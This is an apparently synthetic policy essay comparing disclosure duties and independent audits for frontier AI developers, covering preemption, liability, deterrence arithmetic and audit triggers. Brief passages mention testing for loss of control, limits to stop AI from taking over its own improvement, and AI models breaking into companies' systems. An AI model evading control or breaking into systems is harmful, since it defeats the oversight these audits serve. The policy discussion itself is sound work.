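| Illinois audit | Overridden | Probably overridden, at least for work before release |
| New York City bias audits | Not affected | Not affected, since employers owe them |
| Limits on computing power for AI research | Unclear | Overridden |

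The last row matters because of SB 27, a California bill introduced in December 2026. According to Newsweek, it would let the state limit the computing resources that developers devote to frontier research and require monthly, independently verified reports on how they divide those resources. The FRONTIER Act would probably block the reports, but it may not block the limit on research, which is neither a disclosure nor an audit.

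The draft's transparency and audit duties would also expire after three years. If Congress then renewed the override but let those duties lapse, developers would owe no audit under either state or federal law. A drafter should make the override end whenever the federal duties do, so that states regain their powers.

Neither proposal has become law. The Great American AI Act is still an unintroduced draft, which the House Democratic Commission on AI opposed within hours of its release on June 4, 2026. The FRONTIER Act has been introduced, but its sponsors will have to reintroduce it if Congress doesn't pass it before the new session begins on January 3, 2027. Until Congress acts, the state laws remain in force unless a court blocks them.

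### Audits as evidence in court

An audit report can hurt a company in a lawsuit. If the auditor warned that a safeguard didn't work and the company released the model anyway, an injured person can use the report to argue that the company knew about the danger. In Illinois, part of that evidence will be public because the report must describe material deviations. The Illinois act gives individuals no right to sue for violations, but they could still try to use the report in an ordinary negligence case.

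The company could try to keep the rest confidential by claiming that the audit was part of its lawyers' advice. That is unlikely to work for an audit that the law requires every year. In 2020, a federal court ordered Capital One to hand over a consultant's report on a data breach, despite the involvement of the bank's lawyers, because the bank would have commissioned a similar report even if it had not expected a lawsuit.

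A company that expects its audit report to appear in court has a reason to hire a less thorough auditor. Regulators can offset this by rewarding companies that fix the faults they find. The US Environmental Protection Agency, for example, can waive the punitive part of a fine if a company voluntarily discovers a violation, reports it within 21 days and corrects it, generally within 60 days. That policy excludes violations found through monitoring that the law already requires. A version for mandatory AI audits would therefore have to reward prompt correction regardless of who found the fault.

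A favorable report can also help the company in court. California's SB 813 treats an audit as relevant but not conclusive, much as US courts usually treat compliance with safety regulations in product liability cases. The company can show the jury that an auditor found its safeguards adequate, and the injured person can reply that the auditor tested an earlier version or never tried the attack that caused the harm.

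An early version of SB 813 would have let a developer defeat a claim for injury or property damage by proving that its model was certified when the harm occurred. Supporters of this kind of liability shield argue that it gives companies a strong reason to volunteer for audits. But it also makes a lenient certificate more valuable, and it shifts losses to victims if the auditor made a mistake.

Medical device law may offer a way to limit that danger. In *Riegel v. Medtronic* (2008), the Supreme Court held that federal approval blocked many injury claims over devices that had gone through the most demanding review, which took regulators about 1,200 hours on average. In 1996, it had refused the same protection to a device cleared through a simpler process that averaged 20 hours. An AI audit that only reviews the company's policies should provide no such protection. While auditors lack agreed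 standards, SB 813's approach seems better than blocking claims, even after a demanding test of the released model, because it lets a court consider what each audit missed.

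## Choosing disclosure, audits or both

Published safety frameworks are becoming the usual starting point for regulating frontier AI. *Toward a Federal Framework*, from the Washington think tank CSIS, describes signs of a consensus on them and cites bills in Michigan and Massachusetts as well as the three state laws. People still disagree about who should check what developers publish, and how soon.

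### Disclosure first

John Bailey's *Regulating the Frontier* (2026), from the American Enterprise Institute (AEI), calls mandated transparency "the right starting point" because AI changes faster than prescriptive rules can. If a legislature had written particular tests into a statute in 2023, developers would still be running those tests on models that had long since become too advanced for them.

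Amodei, Anthropic's chief executive, made much the same case about the recent past in a June 2026 essay. He wrote that regulators often lack the information they need, and that people struggle to foresee a technology's effects until it is too late to manage them easily. In 2023 and 2024, Anthropic thought future models might help someone make biological weapons, but it was unclear how best to test for that risk or reduce it, so a detailed law would probably have been ineffective. In July 2025 the company therefore proposed disclosure duties for the largest developers as an interim step while experts worked out standards and evaluation methods (Anthropic's *The Need for Transparency in Frontier AI*).

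Some supporters of disclosure would rely on outside criticism to test developers' safety claims. Under a proposal in the Foundation for American Innovation's *4 Ways to Advance Transparency in Frontier AI Development*, developers would share safety cases, which are structured arguments that a system is safe enough. Scientists and the public could criticize them, but no regulator would have to approve them.

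The argument about speed is a good reason to keep technical rules out of a statute but a weaker reason to leave out audits, because an auditor can check whatever the company currently claims. If a developer replaces its test for biological weapons risk, the next audit can cover the new one. Outside scientists, however, can judge a safety case only on the evidence the developer includes. OpenAI's critics had this problem in the GPT-5.3-Codex dispute, when they could read the company's framework but not its test records.

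Lyons (2026), in *White House AI Vetting Proposal Is Bad Policy*, objects to mandatory government approval of new models, a stronger measure than disclosure or audits. He expects it to do little for security and to harm competition. A legislature can require audits without giving anyone a veto over releases.

### Trust but verify

The Carnegie report by Ziosi and co-authors starts from an "evidence dilemma" in which lawmakers may entrench bad rules by acting early or leave people exposed to serious harm by waiting. In response, it proposes the approach it sees in SB 53, in which disclosure and public checks produce evidence for later rules.

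This position is stronger than disclosure alone because it includes checking from the start. But until California has the staff and access to test developers' claims, it will mostly have to take them on trust.

Several contributors changed jobs after doing the work. Mariano-Florentino Cuéllar, one of the writers, now works at Anthropic, and Dean Ball, an adviser, works at OpenAI. Another writer has joined the California Office of Emergency Services, which receives incident reports under SB 53.

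### Compulsory independent audits

Brundage and colleagues argue that more disclosure can't solve the problem. Many of the details that matter are legitimately secret, and it takes an expert to interpret them. An auditor can read the secret material and publish a conclusion that other people can use.

However, they do not ask for a general legal duty. Their main recommendations for spreading audits are to require them in government purchasing and to clarify insurance coverage for AI risks. These measures would put pressure on companies that want government contracts or insurance, but much less on a developer that keeps its best model for its own research.

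*The Case for Mandatory Pre-Deployment Safety Audits* calls for a legal duty, backed by external standards and the power to block a release that fails them. It argues that the underlying problem is a failure of coordination rather than a lack of transparency. A developer that delays a model to make it safer may lose customers to a rival that doesn't. Publishing both companies' policies won't change that, but a binding standard would hold back both companies' releases until they met it.

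Before an audit can block a model, someone has to write the standard, and a lenient one would give risky models official approval. An audit without blocking power can start sooner because the auditor only has to report the facts, but it does less to slow a race between developers.

Fathom, the organization that helped devise the IVO model, argues more simply in the Washington Examiner's *The uncomfortable truth behind AI debate* that the public relies almost entirely on what developers choose to say about their own products. That is largely right, though Fathom has an interest in seeing its model become law.

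### Doubts about every instrument

Guha and colleagues examine four instruments: disclosure, registration (listing models or companies with the government), licensing (requiring permission to operate) and auditing. They worry most about rules that don't fit the harm. In 2023, a study in which students used chatbots to plan a pandemic received wide press coverage, and lawmakers and commentators were already proposing to restrict language models. Guha and colleagues found that Wikipedia gave much the same pointers as the chatbots. They suggest that controls on laboratories and suppliers of raw materials might work better than controls on models. They also recall that in 2010 people feared amateurs in synthetic biology would soon build dangerous viruses, when most of those amateurs were still learning the basics.

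Their other main objection is that the goals of regulation conflict. An auditor needs to know applicants' race and sex to measure discrimination, but a privacy rule may discourage the employer from collecting that information. Missing data can be a serious problem, since most of New York's audits lacked these details for some applicants.

Part of the essay is out of date because it was written before AI models had broken into other companies' systems, and the danger of cyberattacks is no longer speculative. Its warning about mismatched rules is still useful. Despite the doubts it raises, the essay recommends reporting of harmful events and better oversight of third-party audits, so it is closer to the other positions than it first appears. Cuéllar co-wrote both this essay and the Carnegie report, and Rishi Bommasani co-wrote both this essay and *Frontier AI Auditing*.

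### What OpenAI and Anthropic want

OpenAI had already endorsed the state laws' approach as the basis for a de facto national standard, which it calls "reverse federalism" (MultiState, *State AI Safety Laws Expand as Illinois Adopts Third-Party Oversight*). In September 2026 it asked Congress for mandatory rules based on a model's capabilities, including testing protocols, independent assessment, incident reporting and required pre-release evaluations (Stanciuc, 2026, *OpenAI asks Congress for mandatory national AI safety rules before it adjourns*).

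On September 15, OpenAI's head of global affairs, Chris Lehane, told lawmakers that the company supported the FRONTIER Act's requirement for independent audits. It endorsed only parts of the bill. According to CBS News' *OpenAI backs measure that would require independent audits of AI models*, OpenAI had not backed a federal mandate for outside assessment before.

OpenAI stands to gain because the act would replace several state laws with one federal law, and because the company can afford an audit more easily than a smaller competitor can. The Institute for Security and Technology, reviewing OpenAI's June blueprint, warned that a testing requirement is only as effective as the agency that carries it out.

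In the 16 months to November 2026, Anthropic moved further, from proposing disclosure as an interim step to proposing audits and limits on development. By June 2026, Amodei wanted mandatory testing for risks from cyberattacks, biological weapons, loss of control and automated AI research (Axios' *Anthropic CEO says government should block dangerous AI* (2026)). In November, Amodei's *We Must Pace the Frontier, Part 2* (2026) outlined a law with five parts: risk assessments, testing and auditing, embedded evaluators, speed limits to prevent AI from fully taking over its own improvement, and measures to pace frontier development. The speed limits include a wait of 60 to 90 days before a new model helps build the next one.

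*Top AI builders are telling us plainly* (VandeHei and Allen, 2026) reports that David Sacks, a White House adviser, called the plan "regulatory capture". *Dario Amodei Again Urges Congress to Regulate AI* (Terry, 2026) describes a chilly reception outside Anthropic, although OpenAI and Google DeepMind called for strict limits on the same day. *Who Should Pace the Frontier?* (Karpf, 2026) had pointed out in September that Anthropic was winning the AI race and preparing to go public. Amodei acknowledges that his strategy of pulling rivals toward safer practices works better if Anthropic is ahead. A mandatory wait might protect that lead or give competitors time to catch up, so its effect on the company is hard to predict.

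Anthropic's June framework would cover models trained with more than 10^25 operations, but only if the developer had more than $500 million in AI-related revenue or spent more than $1 billion on AI research and development, according to Quartz (2026). These thresholds would exempt most startups, which weakens the charge that Anthropic wants to burden them with paperwork. Anthropic also says that Congress should not override state laws unless the federal rules are at least as strong as the strongest measures in the framework.

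Drafters are more likely to find self-interest in the details, such as who chooses the auditor, who can redact the report and which state laws would no longer apply.

### When lying pays

A company that cares only about money will lie when its gain exceeds the chance of detection times the fine. The table uses this simple model to show how audits and fines work together. It assumes that a false safety claim wins $20 million in business, and that the chance of detection is 5% under disclosure alone and 40% with audits. It compares California's maximum fine for one violation with the FRONTIER Act's maximum of $1 million a day for a violation lasting 90 days.

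| Maximum fine | Detection needed to deter | Expected fine, disclosure alone | Expected fine, with audits |
|---|---|---|---|
| $1 million | More than 100%, so impossible | $50,000 | $400,000 |
| $90 million | About 22% | $4.5 million | $36 million |

Only the $36 million exceeds the gain. The small fine would not deter the company even if detection were certain, and the large one would still fail with disclosure alone. To deter the company, the fine would have to exceed $400 million if the chance of detection were 5%, or $50 million if it were 40%.

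Both detection rates are invented, and the model leaves out reputation and liability, which could change the result. If exposure also cost the company $50 million in lost customers, the total loss in California would be $51 million. Audits would then be just enough to deter the lie (0.4 × 51 = $20.4 million), but disclosure alone still would not.

The 40% figure also depends on a good audit. If whistleblowers and journalists catch 5% of false claims, an auditor working independently of them has to catch about 37% of all false claims to bring the total to 40%. An auditor who reads only policies might catch almost none of the false claims about how a model behaves.

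Daily fines can also be too small when an auditor exposes a lie quickly. After ten days, the fine is at most $10 million, but the company may already have signed the $20 million contract. A legislature can prevent this by setting a high minimum fine for a deliberately false safety claim, however long the company maintained it.

None of this applies to honest mistakes. A company that believes its own wrong figures isn't lying, although the threat of a fine may make it check them more carefully. An auditor can find wrong figures whether they are mistakes or lies.

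### Matching the instrument to the harm

Disclosure works well when people just lack the information, or when they can easily check whether it is true. But most claims about how a system behaves need to be tested.

| Concern | Suitable instrument | Reason |
|---|---|---|
| Applicants don't know that software scores them | A notice to each applicant | The notice tells them |
| Hiring software favors one group | An outside test with published results | A rejected applicant can't see a pattern across thousands of decisions |
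| A model helps people make weapons | An outside test, with a public verdict and confidential details | A description can't show how the model will answer |
| Thieves could steal model weights | A confidential security audit, with its scope and verdict published | A full public account would help the thieves |
| A developer uses a dangerous model internally | Confidential reports, plus evaluators who can see logs and talk to staff | Outsiders can't query the model |
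| A hospital relies on a sound model for the wrong patients | Rules for the hospital | The developer can't see how doctors use it |

The hospital illustrates Howell's (2026) argument in *Should We Regulate Frontier AI or the Sectors Using It?* that managing risks in the industries that use AI matters as much as managing those of frontier models, and that developers can't do it alone. A health regulator could require the hospital to test the model on its own patients and record when doctors overrule it. Even a very good audit of the developer would probably miss the problem.

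Disclosure without an audit creates false comfort when readers can't tell a false statement from a true one. Examples are "We follow our safety framework" and a failure rate of 0.9% from tests that nobody outside the company has seen. Precise figures may make matters worse, since readers tend to assume that someone measured them properly. If a legislature can't yet require audits, it should at least make companies mark such claims as unverified. A customer choosing between two models would then know that the difference between reported failure rates of 0.9% and 1.2% may mean nothing.

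If an audit's results are not disclosed, the auditor may know exactly how the model performed while the public learns only that an audit took place, as happened when AVERI tested Gemini. This hides too much if customers or voters need the result to make a decision, or if the company chooses the auditor and could replace a strict one without anyone noticing. It also prevents researchers from comparing auditors. Confidentiality is easier to accept for an unfixed security flaw if a regulator receives the full report and can order a repair.

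Even then, the public should learn which version the auditor examined, when, what the auditor could not see and whether the system passed.

### Disclosing first or doing both at once

The main practical argument for starting with disclosure is that published frameworks give auditors commitments to check, and delaying audits gives a regulator time to train staff and write criteria. *From Principles to Rules*, a July 2024 paper, similarly recommends starting with broad principles and adjusting the level of detail over time, because specific rules are easier to enforce but go out of date and encourage box-ticking. But broad principles are the hardest to audit, as the vague audit opinions on platforms' "systemic risks" showed.

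If legislators wait to require audits, they may never do so. Supporters of audits failed to keep them in California's and New York's laws, and neither state has added them since. A long delay also gives developers time to weaken their commitments before the first audit. To discourage this, a law could require the first auditor to compare the developer's current framework with the version in force when the law passed and explain the removal of any commitment.

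Illinois's disclosure and audit duties both start in January 2028. By then, a developer that California's law also covers will have been publishing a framework for two years, so in practice it will face disclosure first and an audit later.

The political calendar in Congress is a reason to put disclosure duties and audits in one bill. Democrats take control of the House and Senate in January 2027 but may face resistance from the White House (Stanton (2026), in *Anthropic CEO names 5 principles for AI rules as Democrats eye oversight*). If they pass a frontier AI law without audits, they may not get another chance soon to add them.

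A single law can still start its duties at different times:

- Companies begin publishing frameworks and keeping test records at once.
- Compliance audits begin a year later.
- Adequacy assessments begin after an agency has set measurable limits.

The law should also specify what happens if the agency misses its deadline, since late standards helped delay the EU's high-risk duties. For example, the assessments could begin anyway, under criteria the auditors publish.

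### What should trigger an audit

Company size is the simplest trigger for an audit because everyone knows in advance who needs one, but a revenue test alone misses well-funded startups. Anthropic's proposal reduces this problem by counting either revenue or research spending. An agency would review the criteria at least once a year.

Audits after an incident direct scarce experts to a known problem, but they come after the harm and often depend on the company to report it. The Institute for Law & AI's *The EU AI Act Mandates AI Incident Reporting* reports that OpenAI did not report a May 2026 incident involving RubyGems, a software distribution service, and has not said whether it reported a June breach of an Australian government health portal. Uncertainty about what the law covers may be part of the reason. If a report automatically led to an audit, companies would have another reason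 to read the reporting duty narrowly. The incident itself should therefore trigger the audit, whether the regulator learns of it from the company, a victim or a newspaper.

Random selection suits hiring software, where thousands of employers may need checking and few will ever report an incident. It can deter companies that never get an audit, but only if they run a high enough risk of one. Suppose a regulator audits one company in five each year, auditors catch 80% of false claims, and other sources catch 5%. The chance of detection is then

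1 − 0.95 × (1 − 0.2 × 0.8) ≈ 20%

That is slightly below the 22% needed in the $90 million example. Auditing one company in four would raise it to 24%, which is just enough.

Because there are only a handful of frontier developers, a regulator can audit all of them every year and randomly choose which claims to examine in depth. If a developer makes 200 checkable claims and the auditor draws 40, a single false claim has a 20% chance of being in the sample. If five are false, the chance of drawing at least one is about 68%. The auditor should always test the few claims that matter most, such as those about biological weapons, and sample only from the rest.

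A legislature can combine these triggers. *Responsible Innovation at the Frontier* (Americans for Responsible Innovation, 2026) proposes that developers choose accredited private verifiers but also undergo government-assigned audits. Developers would report confidentially, every quarter and after any material change, on how much of their research AI has automated. Those reports could also trigger audits. If AI did 30% of a developer's research in one quarter and 70% in the next, the government could send in an auditor before anything went wrong.
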